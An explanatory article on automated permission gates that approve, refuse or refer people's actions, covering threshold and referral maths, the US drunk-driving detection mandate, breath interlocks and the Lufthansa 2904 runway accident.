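# AI as a permission gate on human actions, and who is responsible for the result

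## What a permission gate is

A permission gate is a system that must approve a person's action before it takes effect. The person who starts the action is the initiator, such as a machinist who presses a start button, a shopper who taps a card or a doctor who enters a prescription. The gate approves the action, refuses it or holds it for someone else to review. Each gate has an owner, the organisation that installs it, sets how cautious it is and decides who may overrule it. Some gates apply a fixed rule, while others estimate how likely the action is to cause harm using machine learning, which is software that derives its behaviour from examples instead of written instructions.

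A permission gate is a check between a person's act and its effect, and different fields have different names for it. Machine-safety engineers call it an interlock, designers of hospital software call it a hard stop, and driving researchers call it "protection". *How To Mistake-Proof the Design*, a guide for health care, uses the psychologist Donald Norman's term "forcing function" for a design in which failure at one stage prevents the next stage from happening.

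### Approving an AI, and taking advice from one

At a permission gate, a person cannot act until a machine approves. Much of the policy debate about AI concerns the opposite arrangement, in which a machine decides or proposes and a person approves. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Safeguards designed for one arrangement do not automatically work for the other. For example, a rule that only requires a human somewhere in the process does not help a shopper whose card the bank's software has declined, because the shopper already meets that requirement.

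Some writers on human control would object to gates on principle. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes that people grant AI systems full autonomy only for low-risk routine work, such as data input, and says that human choices must shape the final outcome. On that account, a system that keeps human decisions from taking effect fundamentally undermines human control. Read literally, this would rule out even the guard on an industrial saw. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue instead that whether a person should have the last word depends on the context, because people overlook things, run out of time and do not always heed warnings. The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because the two papers use different kinds of examples. *Human-controllable AI* discusses a physician who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion and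 may well know more than the tool, while Inagaki and Sheridan discuss a driver who is about to steer into the path of a car he has not seen. Who should have the last word depends largely on who has the better information at that moment and whether there is time to argue.

Advice is easier to distinguish from a gate, at least in principle. The EDPS describes decision-support systems as making recommendations and leaving the final decision to a person. The person can ignore the advice and act anyway, whereas a gate makes the action wait. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, draws the same distinction for cars. A warning leaves the driver as the final authority, while a system that blocks the steering moves authority to the machine. Such a system fits poorly with the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have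 their vehicles under control in all circumstances. In practice the distinction can blur. The EDPS points out that when a person accepts a recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated.

### One action, from request to record

Suppose a hospital doctor orders a blood thinner for a patient. The order is an explicit request, and the gate checks it before the pharmacy fills it. Other gates have to infer the request. In the system that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, a computer uses signs such as more frequent glances at the side mirror to infer that a driver means to change lanes, so it can be wrong about what the driver is doing before it begins to assess the danger.

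Next the gate collects evidence on the patient's other drugs, recent kidney tests, age and allergies. It can use only what someone has entered. If the doctor plans to stop a conflicting drug that evening but has not yet recorded this, the gate uses outdated information.

The gate uses the evidence to produce a risk estimate. A table of forbidden drug combinations gives a yes or a no, while a learned model gives something more like a probability, such as a hypothetical 8 per cent chance of a serious bleed. The gate then compares the estimate with a threshold, the estimated probability of harm above which it refuses the order, and issues a verdict. It may pass the order, refuse it, or make a referral, which means holding the order and sending it to another person or another check.

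Some refusals are firmer than others. A soft stop is a warning that the initiator can dismiss, sometimes after giving a reason. Most soft stops require only that the user acknowledge the alert, according to Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018) in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*. A soft stop is therefore close to advice, but it still counts as a gate because the order does not proceed until the doctor responds. A hard stop is a refusal that the initiator cannot overrule alone, but Feldman and colleagues describe some that lift once the doctor has consulted a pharmacist or a medical specialist.

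That consultation is the override route, the way to go ahead in spite of the gate. Factories have such routes too. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard for guard interlocks, has separate provisions for escape, auxiliary and emergency releases of a locked guard. It also has a chapter on designs that reduce people's motivation to defeat the interlock, because when the official route is slow or missing, workers may make their own, for example by taping down a switch.

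The last part is the record, a log of the request, the evidence, the estimate, the verdict and any override, with the name of the person who made the override. The record has no effect during the action, but after an accident it may be the only way to tell whether the gate approved a dangerous order or the doctor overrode its refusal.

### Four kinds of gate

The oldest and simplest permission gate is the safety interlock. The British standard *Safety of machinery. Interlocking devices associated with guards* (BSI, 2025) describes devices that stop the hazardous parts of a machine from working under specified conditions, usually when a guard is open. According to *Machine Safeguarding*, a training page from the US agency NOAA, closing the guard should not restart the machine by itself. Closing it restores permission to run, but the operator still has to start the machine.

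A payment block refuses or holds a payment that somebody has ordered from an account. Card companies use patterns of behaviour to predict which transactions may be fraudulent, and a bank can decline a purchase at the till based on such a prediction. Unlike other permission gates, a payment block acts without identifying the person who ordered the payment, who may be a thief or the owner of the money.

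A prescription check compares a drug order with the patient's record, then warns the prescriber, blocks the order or lets it through without comment. The prescriber is a trained professional who often has information that the software lacks. A wrong decision by the software harms the patient, not the prescriber.

A weapon that withholds fire checks a shot a soldier has ordered and blocks it if, for example, its sensors indicate a civilian at the aim point. It is nearly the opposite of an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person's command. People can die whether or not the weapon allows the shot, since blocking it may leave the soldier or others undefended.

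### From fixed rules to estimates

An interlock on a guard uses a switch to check one thing, whether the guard is closed. More elaborate fixed rules work the same way. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on safety at the particle detectors of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, describes automatic interlocks that act when monitored conditions, such as signs of a cooling failure, reach predefined limits. An engineer can say in advance what such a device will do at any reading. When it goes wrong, either a part has broken or somebody chose a bad limit.

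Fixed rules can catch only the dangers that people can write down, and nobody has managed to write a short rule that distinguishes a thief using a stolen card from a cardholder on holiday. A learned model uses past cases whose outcomes are known to learn how to tell them apart, and it can weigh many weak signs at once. But its decisions are harder for the gate's owner to predict. Porter, Ryan and colleagues explain in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) that machine learning lets a system reach its goals without explicit instructions, which leaves more uncertainty about its outputs than traditional software does.

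The bigger change is that error becomes part of normal operation. Inagaki and Sheridan's model of the lane change shows how. The system stops an unsafe lane change only if it detects the manoeuvre and also rates the traffic as unsafe. If errors in these two steps are independent, as the model assumes, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{stopped} \mid \text{unsafe}) = P(\text{detected}) \times P(\text{rated unsafe} \mid \text{unsafe})$$

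With illustrative values of 0.95 and 0.90, the product is 0.855, so between 14 and 15 of every 100 unsafe lane changes get through even when nothing malfunctions. If the same system wrongly rates safe traffic as unsafe 5 per cent of the time, it also blocks 0.95 × 0.05, or nearly 5 of every 100 safe lane changes.

These figures are for what Inagaki and Sheridan call hard protection, in which the car ignores the driver's steering for a while. In soft protection, the wheel stiffens, but a driver who pushes harder can overcome it. The first product must then also be multiplied by the share of drivers who give up the manoeuvre when they feel the resistance. If that share is 70 per cent, the system prevents about 60 of 100 unsafe lane changes instead of 85 or 86. It interferes wrongly just as often as hard protection, but each instance does less harm because the driver can still change lanes.

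Somebody has to choose the threshold, and no choice suits everyone. Inagaki and Sheridan observe that engineers tend to be cautious, accepting more false alarms than missed dangers, and that drivers would want different thresholds depending on their skill and how they perceive risk. Refusals also become harder to resolve, because a shopper whose payment scored slightly too high may not know what to put right, whereas a machinist can see the open guard and close it.

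European law has begun to treat learned gates as a separate category. Under the EU's new machinery rules, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), an outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. The European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists these components as one of six higher-risk categories. The rules become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) by the safety equipment maker Pilz. They cover machinery, so they don't apply to a bank's fraud model. Fixed rules are still widely used, often alongside learned ones. For example, a model may produce a score, and a written rule then determines whether that score leads to a refusal.

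### How a gated action goes wrong

The doctor's order for a blood thinner can end badly in four ways. One is a false pass, in which the gate allows an order it should have stopped and the patient bleeds.

In a false block, the gate blocks an order that should have gone ahead. If the doctor complies, the patient goes without the drug and may suffer a clot. This harm is easy to miss because it comes from something that did not happen, and the log shows the same block and compliance as it would if the gate had been right.

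When a doctor gives a drug despite the gate's refusal and the patient bleeds, the bad outcome does not prove that the override was a mistake. If the gate refused at an estimated risk of 8 per cent and the estimate was accurate, about 92 of 100 such overrides would end without a bleed, and some of those patients would have badly needed the drug. Judging the doctor's decision requires considering what the doctor knew when making it.

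The gate itself can also fail. If the software crashes or the allergy list does not load, what happens to the order depends on the default, which is the behaviour the gate owner has set for such failures. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) calls it an obviously critical failure when a protection mechanism does not act as intended, and adds that its other malfunctions can endanger people too. The owner cannot always make up for an outage with a notice telling staff to take care. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* argues that a written procedure cannot replace automatic protection where a hazard develops faster than people can react.

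### Four senses of "responsible"

Asking who is responsible for any of these outcomes can be confusing because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. In the story, the captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, but he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The courts held him legally responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. Porter and colleagues adapt Hart's distinctions to AI.

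Causal responsibility belongs to anything that was a cause of the outcome, even if it was not the only or main cause. Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as a captain's duty to his passengers. Legal responsibility means being liable to be punished, made to pay compensation or given some other legal sanction. Moral responsibility belongs to someone who brought the outcome about by choice and could reasonably have foreseen it. That person deserves blame if, in doing so, they fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another.

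One person can be responsible in some of these senses and not in others. A doctor who obeys a mistaken hard stop is one cause of the patient's clot, but is not morally responsible if there was no way to override the stop, because moral responsibility requires a real choice. A hospital can be liable for an employee's negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, notes that this vicarious responsibility does not require having contributed to the harm. The gate can be a cause, and its designers can assign it tasks, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot be liable or blameworthy, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise. Liability and blame must therefore fall on people and institutions, unless none of them meets the conditions, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

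## How a risk score becomes a refusal

To turn a risk estimate into a decision, the gate owner has to weigh the harm of wrongly allowing an action against the harm of wrongly blocking it. An 8 per cent chance of a serious bleed may be too high for a drug the patient could do without, but acceptable for one that keeps the patient alive.

### Deriving the threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that an action will cause harm, $L$ the loss from a false pass and $B$ the loss from a false block. If the gate lets the action through, the expected loss, meaning the average over many such cases, is $pL$. If the gate refuses, the refusal is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so the expected loss is $(1-p)B$. Refusing costs less on average when

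$$pL > (1-p)B$$

Moving the terms in $p$ to one side gives $p(B+L) > B$, and therefore

$$p > \frac{B}{B+L}$$

Suppose a false block does 10 units of harm and a false pass does 1,000. The threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent, so the gate refuses a drug order that carries an 8 per cent risk. If going without the drug would do the patient 100 units of harm instead of 10, the threshold rises to 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent, and the gate allows the same order.

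The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss from a false pass to the loss from a false block. It is 50 per cent when the two losses are equal, and it falls as the ratio rises. The gate owner counts only its own losses, so an owner who has to compensate people for one kind of error will move the threshold to reduce those errors. Some owners also set a band of scores in which the gate refers the action to a person.

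An owner who follows this rule will block many harmless actions on purpose. Of 100 actions that score 1 per cent, about 99 would have ended well. Refusing all 100 loses 99 × 10 = 990, while allowing them all loses 1,000 on average, so refusing is slightly better even though nearly every refusal is a mistake.

### Calibration, sensitivity and specificity

The rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often harm occurs. About 1 in 100 of the actions it scores at 1 per cent should cause harm. If a model overstates every risk fivefold, an action it scores at 1 per cent has a real risk of 0.2 per cent. The average loss would be 2 from passing that action and almost 10 from refusing it, but the gate refuses it anyway. Such a model may still rank actions perfectly from safest to most dangerous, so a test of ranking alone would miss the fault. An owner can check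 calibration by grouping past actions by score and counting how many in each group caused harm. But nobody finds out how the refused actions would have ended, so evidence is thinnest for the scores that lead to refusals.

Two other measures describe how well a gate separates harmful from harmless actions at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of harmful actions it refuses, and specificity is the share of harmless actions it lets through. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, because the gate refuses more of both kinds of action.

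Neither measure gives the share of refusals that are correct, which also depends on the base rate, or how common harmful actions are to begin with. Take a gate with 99 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity, and suppose that 100 of every 100,000 actions are harmful. The gate refuses 99 of the harmful actions. It also refuses 1 per cent of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 999. Only 99 of its 1,098 refusals are correct, or 9 per cent. With base rate $r$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the general formula is

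$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{refused}) = \frac{rs}{rs + (1-r)(1-c)}$$

About 1 in 1,000 actions here is harmful. If a gate catches nearly all of them, half of its refusals will be correct only if it wrongly blocks about the same share of harmless actions, 1 in 1,000.

A gate can be worth having even if most of its refusals are false. If a false refusal causes a loss of 10 and a harmful action causes a loss of 1,000, the 99 correct refusals prevent losses of 99,000 and the 999 false ones cause losses of 9,990. But tests with an artificial base rate can mislead developers. In a laboratory trial where half of the actions are harmful, 99 per cent of this gate's refusals would be correct. A model trained on such trials and not adjusted for the real base rate would give risk estimates that are far too high.

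### The US plan for cars that detect drunk drivers

In 2021 the US Congress ordered a permission gate for every new passenger car. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act gave the government three years to issue a standard, a task that falls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, sets out the two methods the law allows. A car may monitor the driver's performance to identify whether the driver "may be impaired", detect whether the driver's blood alcohol concentration has reached the legal limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre, or do both. The technology must work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action by the people in the car, and must "prevent or limit" driving when it detects a problem.

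The choice of method affects which refusals count as mistakes. In the January 2024 notice that opened the rulemaking, which has the same title, NHTSA distinguishes drunk driving, or driving at or above the legal limit, from alcohol-impaired driving, in which alcohol weakens driving skills, sometimes at lower concentrations. Refusing a driver who is weaving at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.06 would be correct if the system monitors driving performance, but a false block if it checks only whether the driver has reached the legal limit.

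NHTSA and an industry non-profit have been developing breath and touch sensors since 2008. PolitiFact reported in 2022 that the breath sensor would sit in the door or on the steering wheel, and the touch sensor on the ignition button or gearshift. The touch sensor estimates alcohol from how light interacts with the skin. Camera systems infer impairment from signs such as eye glances and facial features, sometimes together with data on the car's movement within its lane.

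None of these was ready for sale in early 2026. NHTSA's earlier report of the same title, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (December 2024), describes a review of 331 technologies. The reviewers found no commercial product that could estimate a driver's alcohol level or identify alcohol impairment during driving. Breath and touch sensing were the furthest along, and it was unknown how well a car's movements alone could indicate drinking. The agency's findings had not changed materially by February 2026.

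### What 99.9 per cent accuracy would mean

Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year. In the February report, NHTSA also cites an estimate by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. Together, these figures imply that about one trip in 1,800 involves alcohol-impaired driving. NHTSA has not decided how accurate the technology must be, but it warns that even 99.9 per cent accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both drivers who are wrongly restricted and impaired drivers who are missed.

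If the detector wrongly refuses 0.1 per cent of the 226.9 billion sober trips, that is about 227 million wrongful refusals a year, or more than 600,000 a day. It would correctly refuse about 126.9 million impaired trips and miss 127,000, so only about 36 per cent of its refusals would be correct.

This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both 99.9 per cent, though the same overall accuracy is possible with very different values for the two. For example, a car with no detector would allow every trip and be correct on 99.94 per cent of them, because so few drivers are impaired. The calculation also treats each episode as one trip, combines a 2020 estimate of episodes with a trip count from a 2022 survey, and assumes every car on the road has a detector.

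The most doubtful assumption is that errors fall evenly across sober trips. Most drivers have drunk nothing, and a breath sensor is less likely to misread 0.00 as 0.08 than to misread 0.07 as 0.08. NHTSA's complaint is about error rates "around the legal limit". If the 0.1 per cent error rate applied only to trips by people who had drunk something, and those were, hypothetically, 5 per cent of all trips, there would be about 11 million false blocks. NHTSA does not show how it reached its range, but errors clustering near the limit, or a smaller number of equipped cars, could explain why the range is so far below 227 million. Clustering would probably reduce false blocks less with cameras, since a sober driver who is tired or ill may look impaired.

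NHTSA puts the cost to society of deaths in alcohol-related crashes at about $165 billion in 2023. Dividing that by 127 million episodes gives a rough estimate for $L$ of about $1,300 per impaired trip. Most such trips end without a crash, so $p$ here is the probability that the driver is impaired and $L$ is an average over all impaired trips. The last column below shows how much a false block could cost, on average, before false blocks outweighed the benefit. The calculation assumes that refused drunk drivers stay off the road, and it leaves out injuries and the price of the equipment.

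| Sensitivity and specificity | False blocks a year | Impaired trips missed | Refusals that are correct | Break-even cost of a false block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 23 million | 13,000 | 85% | $7,300 |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 127,000 | 36% | $730 |
| 99% | 2.3 billion | 1.3 million | 5% | $72 |
| 95% | 11.3 billion | 6.4 million | 1% | $14 |

On these assumptions a 99.9 per cent detector would be worth having even though nearly two-thirds of its refusals were wrong, because $730 is far more than most people lose by waiting or calling a taxi. At 95 per cent the figure falls to $14, which is less than the cost of one lost shift at work. Drivers might reject even the 99.9 per cent detector, because someone who makes 1,000 trips a year would face about one false refusal a year. At 99 per cent they would face about ten. NHTSA knows of no technology whose makers claim anything close to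 99.9 per cent.

### Breath interlocks for convicted drivers

US courts and licensing authorities can already impose a similar gate on people arrested for or convicted of drunk driving. An ignition interlock is a breath tester wired into a car's ignition, and the engine will not start if the driver's reading is above a set level. Walford (2026) explains in *In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts* that the device also requires new samples at random intervals during the journey, so that a sober friend cannot supply the only breath. Because the driver has to blow into it, an interlock is not passive and would not satisfy section 24220.

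Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), a campaign group, collects figures from the main interlock suppliers. According to its *Ignition Interlock Report* (2026), the devices stopped 2,656,155 attempts to start a car in 2025 at readings of 0.02 or more, the level at which most states set them. Of those readings, 336,883, or about 13 per cent, were at 0.08 or above. The other 87 per cent were correct refusals for convicted drivers ordered not to drink before driving, but they would be false positives, as NHTSA defines them, in a car that enforced the ordinary limit of 0.08.

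MADD counts stops but not tests, so its totals do not give the base rate or the share of refusals that were correct. They also do not show why stops at 0.08 or above fell from 404,930 in 2023 to 336,883 in 2025, which could reflect fewer attempts or fewer devices. But a conviction selects for people who have driven drunk before, so a refusal is more likely to be correct on an interlock car. If, hypothetically, drivers over the limit made 1 per cent of starts on these cars, a 99.9 per cent accurate detector would be right in about 91 per cent of its refusals, compared with 36 per cent among all drivers.

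A false block also tends to take less away from this group, at least in law, because the usual alternative is a suspended licence and the interlock allows trips they could not otherwise legally make. Suspension is a weak gate in practice because nothing in the car enforces it. MADD cites an estimate by the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators that 75 per cent of people continue to drive on a suspended licence.

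According to MADD, the CDC found that interlocks cut repeat offences by 67 per cent compared with suspension alone, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, found that laws requiring interlocks for all convicted drunk drivers reduce drunk-driving deaths by 26 per cent. Blocked starts alone are unlikely to account for the fall in deaths. NHTSA's figures imply roughly one death for every 10,000 impaired trips, so at average risk the 336,883 starts blocked in 2025 would have prevented about 33 deaths, while a 26 per cent cut would amount to thousands nationwide. Convicted drivers may be much more dangerous than average, and the 26 per cent estimate may also reflect other differences between states. Many users may also stop trying to drive after drinking because they expect a refusal, an effect that a log of refusals would not record.

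### Arguments over the mandate

The safety case for extending such a gate to everyone is strong. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes that involved a driver at or above the limit, about 30 per cent of all road deaths. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* gives NHTSA's figure for 2024 as 11,904. MADD's fact sheet *HALT Drunk Driving Law* (2026) cites an IIHS estimate that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year. Preventing that many deaths, about five in six of the current total, would require nearly every car on the road to have a detector that rarely missed and that drivers could not easily bypass. Far fewer lives would be saved in the first years, because the mandate covers only new cars.

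MADD also argues that the technology is cheap and already exists. It puts the cost at single-digit dollars per car where an existing driver camera needs only new software, and at $150 to $200 initially for the breath sensor. It points to the supplier Smart Eye, which announced in January 2026 that two Japanese models would have its alcohol detection in 2028. NHTSA could still be right that nothing is ready, because a camera may well detect many drunk drivers and still block far too many sober ones.

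Proving that a detector is good enough will also be hard. By law, a federal standard must be objective enough for a manufacturer to know with certainty whether a car will pass. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates the breath of an impaired person, but it has no production cars with breath or touch systems to test. Because drunk driving is rare, a car could falsely refuse only about one sober trip in 16,000 if 90 per cent of its refusals are to be correct. To be 95 per cent confident that a car meets that limit, testers would need about 48,000 sober trials in a row without a false refusal.

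Streetsblog USA's *experts urge feds to get impaired driving tech right* (2024) reports that critics fear a system that disables a car in a dangerous situation because the driver blinked or swerved on ice. The threshold formula supports part of this worry. An average value of $B$, the harm from a false block, is wrong for someone fleeing a wildfire, for whom $B$ might be 100,000 and $L$ 1,000. The threshold for that trip would be 99 per cent, but the car cannot directly detect the trip's purpose. The law lets a car "limit" driving instead of preventing it, so a standard could reduce this harm by permitting travel at low speed.

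A refusal is also much riskier once the car is moving. NHTSA notes that another vehicle might hit a car that stops in its lane, and that the stop could leave an impaired driver stranded in an unfamiliar area. Here even a correct refusal does damage. If that damage is $C$, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{B}{B+L-C}$$

Suppose stopping in traffic causes 500 units of harm whether the driver is drunk or sober, while letting a drunk driver continue causes 1,000. With $B$ and $C$ both at 500, the threshold is 50 per cent. The same detector should therefore require much stronger evidence to stop a moving car than to keep a parked one from leaving. This puts systems that rely on lane position at a disadvantage, because they have no evidence until the car is on the road.

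Better accuracy would not resolve concerns about privacy. MADD says the law does not authorise anyone to collect, store or sell driver data, but not authorising these practices is weaker than banning them. MADD also rejects any technology that gives the government or police access. Consumer Reports notes that carmakers have sold driving data without customers' knowledge and that some drivers' insurance premiums rose as a result. Its privacy director, Justin Brookman, wants the sensors to work only within the car and warns that people who distrust them may try to defeat them.

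Opponents often call the device a "kill switch", which can mean either that the government could switch off cars remotely or that a car would restrict its own use. Kelley Blue Book describes rumours of the first. Section 24220 calls for the second, and PolitiFact found no mention of a kill switch in the bill.

### The rule's status in late 2026

NHTSA missed the original deadline of November 2024 and gave no date for a proposal in its February 2026 report. Over the summer the agency planned a study of driver monitoring that combines several sources of data, with public comments open until 10 August, according to The National Law Review. NHTSA also sought approval to study a dashboard warning light for the technology.

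Opponents in Congress have tried to stop the rule. On 4 June the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 for a spending bill that would block funds for developing it (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’*, 2026). In July, *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'* (McGreevy, 2026) reported on a bill by Representative Scott Perry to repeal the mandate on grounds of privacy and cost.

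*KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), an opinion column critical of the mandate, reports that NHTSA had neither issued nor formally proposed a rule as of 24 October 2026. The law allows the deadline to be extended by up to three years, to 15 November 2027.

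## What the gate does when it is uncertain or broken

The threshold rule assumes a usable risk estimate and a gate that can only pass or refuse. But the estimate may be so close to the threshold that a small error would reverse the decision, the evidence may be missing or contradictory, or the gate may not be running. Each of these conditions needs its own default.

### Close calls, bad inputs and outages

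Suppose the gate puts the risk of a bleed at 1.1 per cent. If a false block costs 10 and a false pass 1,000, refusing the order costs about 9.9 on average and passing it costs 11. The difference is small, so it would be worth paying a pharmacist to settle the question.

If a kidney test is missing, many learned models will still produce a score, and the score may not show that an important input was absent. The same can happen if the record contains two body weights 40 kg apart. The gate therefore needs to check its inputs before it scores them, and the sensible default is to request the missing item. Referring the case to a pharmacist who also lacks the test result would add little.

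During an outage, the gate may be unable to produce estimates for any orders for hours. Referring every order to the pharmacists would overwhelm them. The owner has to decide in advance whether to allow all orders, refuse them all or use a simpler check, such as a printed list of forbidden drug combinations.

### Adding referral to the choice

Let $c$ be the cost of a referral, which includes the reviewer's time and the harm that the delay does. If the reviewer always reaches the right answer, referral is the cheapest verdict when $c$ is below both $pL$, the expected loss from passing, and $(1-p)B$, the expected loss from refusing. That gives a band of scores:

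$$\frac{c}{L} < p < 1-\frac{c}{B}$$

With $B = 10$, $L = 1{,}000$ and $c = 2$, the gate refers every order that scores between 0.2 and 80 per cent. The two-way rule would refuse an order at 8 per cent, at an average cost of 9.2, but the gate refers it to a pharmacist at a cost of 2. Referral saves the most at the old threshold of about 1 per cent, where passing and refusing both cost about 9.9 on average. If a referral costs more than this, the gate refers no orders.

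In 1970, C. K. Chow published a rule for when a system should decline to decide. Machine-learning researchers call this the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two kinds of error that each carry a penalty of 1. If a referral carries a penalty of 0.2, the system declines to decide when each answer has between a 20 and 80 per cent chance of being right. According to the paper, the system only needs to know which side of each cut-off the probability falls on, not its exact value.

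Even that can be hard to establish. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the scores are estimated from data, as a learned model's are. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an alternative that uses the gate's error rates at different thresholds to find the pair with the lowest total cost. It has done better than Chow's rule on real data, but the owner still has to assign numbers to the costs, which are often unknown.

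Chow's rule also does not account for what the reviewer is good at. A pharmacist may be as unsure as the model about a borderline order, but immediately see that the model's confident score on another order is based on a mistyped weight. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag developed in 2020, trains the referral rule on experts' past decisions as well as on outcomes. The system can then refer cases that a person is likely to judge better. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most of this research considers one model and one human and learns the rule from past data.

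### When referral fails

Referring a decision to someone else is useless when the answer would come too late. A driver changing lanes cannot wait for a review, so a gate that holds the steering until someone decides has in effect refused the lane change.

It also fails when the reviewer is not accurate enough. Suppose the pharmacist passes 20 per cent of the dangerous orders and blocks 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The average cost of a referral becomes

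$$c + 0.2\,pL + 0.1\,(1-p)B$$

The band in which referral is the best choice shrinks from between 0.2 and 80 per cent to between about 0.4 and 3.3 per cent. At a score of 8 per cent, the expected loss from a referral is about 19, twice that from refusing the order, because the pharmacist would approve too many dangerous orders. A reviewer who has the same evidence as the gate and interprets it no better adds work without improving the decision.

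A person's accuracy can change during a shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human performance as varying with the work already done and sets upper and lower limits on the workload. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a harder case, in which the available experts change and an expert's accuracy can drift between perfect and random guessing. A referral rule based on last year's records would keep sending cases to an expert whose accuracy had since fallen.

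Queues cause trouble sooner than owners might expect. If a pharmacist can review 10 orders an hour on average, and both arrivals and review times vary randomly, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from referral to answer as $1/(10-\lambda)$ hours, where $\lambda$ is the number of orders arriving per hour. The average is 30 minutes at 8 orders an hour, two hours at 9.5 and ten hours at 9.9. If each review counts as a loss of 1 and each hour of delay as a loss of 2, the total loss from a referral rises from 2 to 5 and then to 21. Since a referral is never worth more than 9.9 here, the gate would do better in the last case with no referrals.

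*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the cost of a referral depend on the state of the queue, so the range of scores that the gate refers should narrow as the queue grows. When a referral costs 5, for example, the gate should refer only orders that score between 0.5 and 50 per cent. In the paper's setting, the system learns the right answer only for referred cases, and only after the expert has reviewed them, so a long queue also delays the correction of the model's mistakes.

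### Fail-open, fail-closed and safe states

If a gate cannot judge an action and nobody else can either, it must allow the action or refuse it. A fire exit with an electric lock should fail open so people can leave during a power cut, but a bank vault should fail closed.

During an outage, the best available estimate of the probability of harm is usually the base rate $r$. Under the threshold formula, the gate should then refuse everything if $r$ exceeds $B/(B+L)$. With the same losses as before and 1 harmful action in 1,000, the average loss per action is 1 if the gate allows everything and about 10 if it refuses everything. The gate should therefore fail open, even though a false pass is 100 times as bad as a false block. If 5 in 100 actions were harmful, the average losses would be 50 and 9.5, and the gate should fail closed.

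This reasoning holds only if a correct refusal does no harm, which requires a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without hurting anyone. A saw is in a safe state when its motor is off, so a broken wire in its guard switch should stop the motor. A car in moving traffic or an aircraft halfway down a wet runway cannot reach a safe state immediately.

### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 arriving in Warsaw from Frankfurt ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people aboard died and 51 were seriously injured. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes a gate that worked as designed and blocked braking devices the crew needed.

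The A320's ground spoilers are wing panels that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Its thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards, would deploy only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers required either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.

There is good reason to keep reversers locked in the air. The US aviation regulator's account of the Lauda Air accident, FAA's *Boeing 767-300ER*, explains that manufacturers had tested whether pilots could control an aircraft with a reverser open in flight, but only at low speed with the engine idling. The accident showed that the danger was much greater at higher speeds. Requiring a signal from both sides also prevents one faulty switch from releasing the reversers in flight, but it means that one switch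 can keep them locked on the ground.

The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and had added 20 knots to their approach speed. They also banked to the right against a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, but the left gear did not register contact until nine seconds later, with 1,275 m left. Until then the right side indicated that the aircraft was on the ground and the left that it was flying, and the logic treated the aircraft as flying when the two disagreed. The wheel brakes, which depended on the wheels turning fast enough, started about four seconds after that.

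The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots. If it had slowed from first contact at the same average rate as it did between full touchdown and the runway's end, it would have stopped in about 2,000 m, and it had 2,030 m. Immediate braking might therefore just have kept it on the runway, although it would probably have slowed less at first, while its wings still held up part of its weight.

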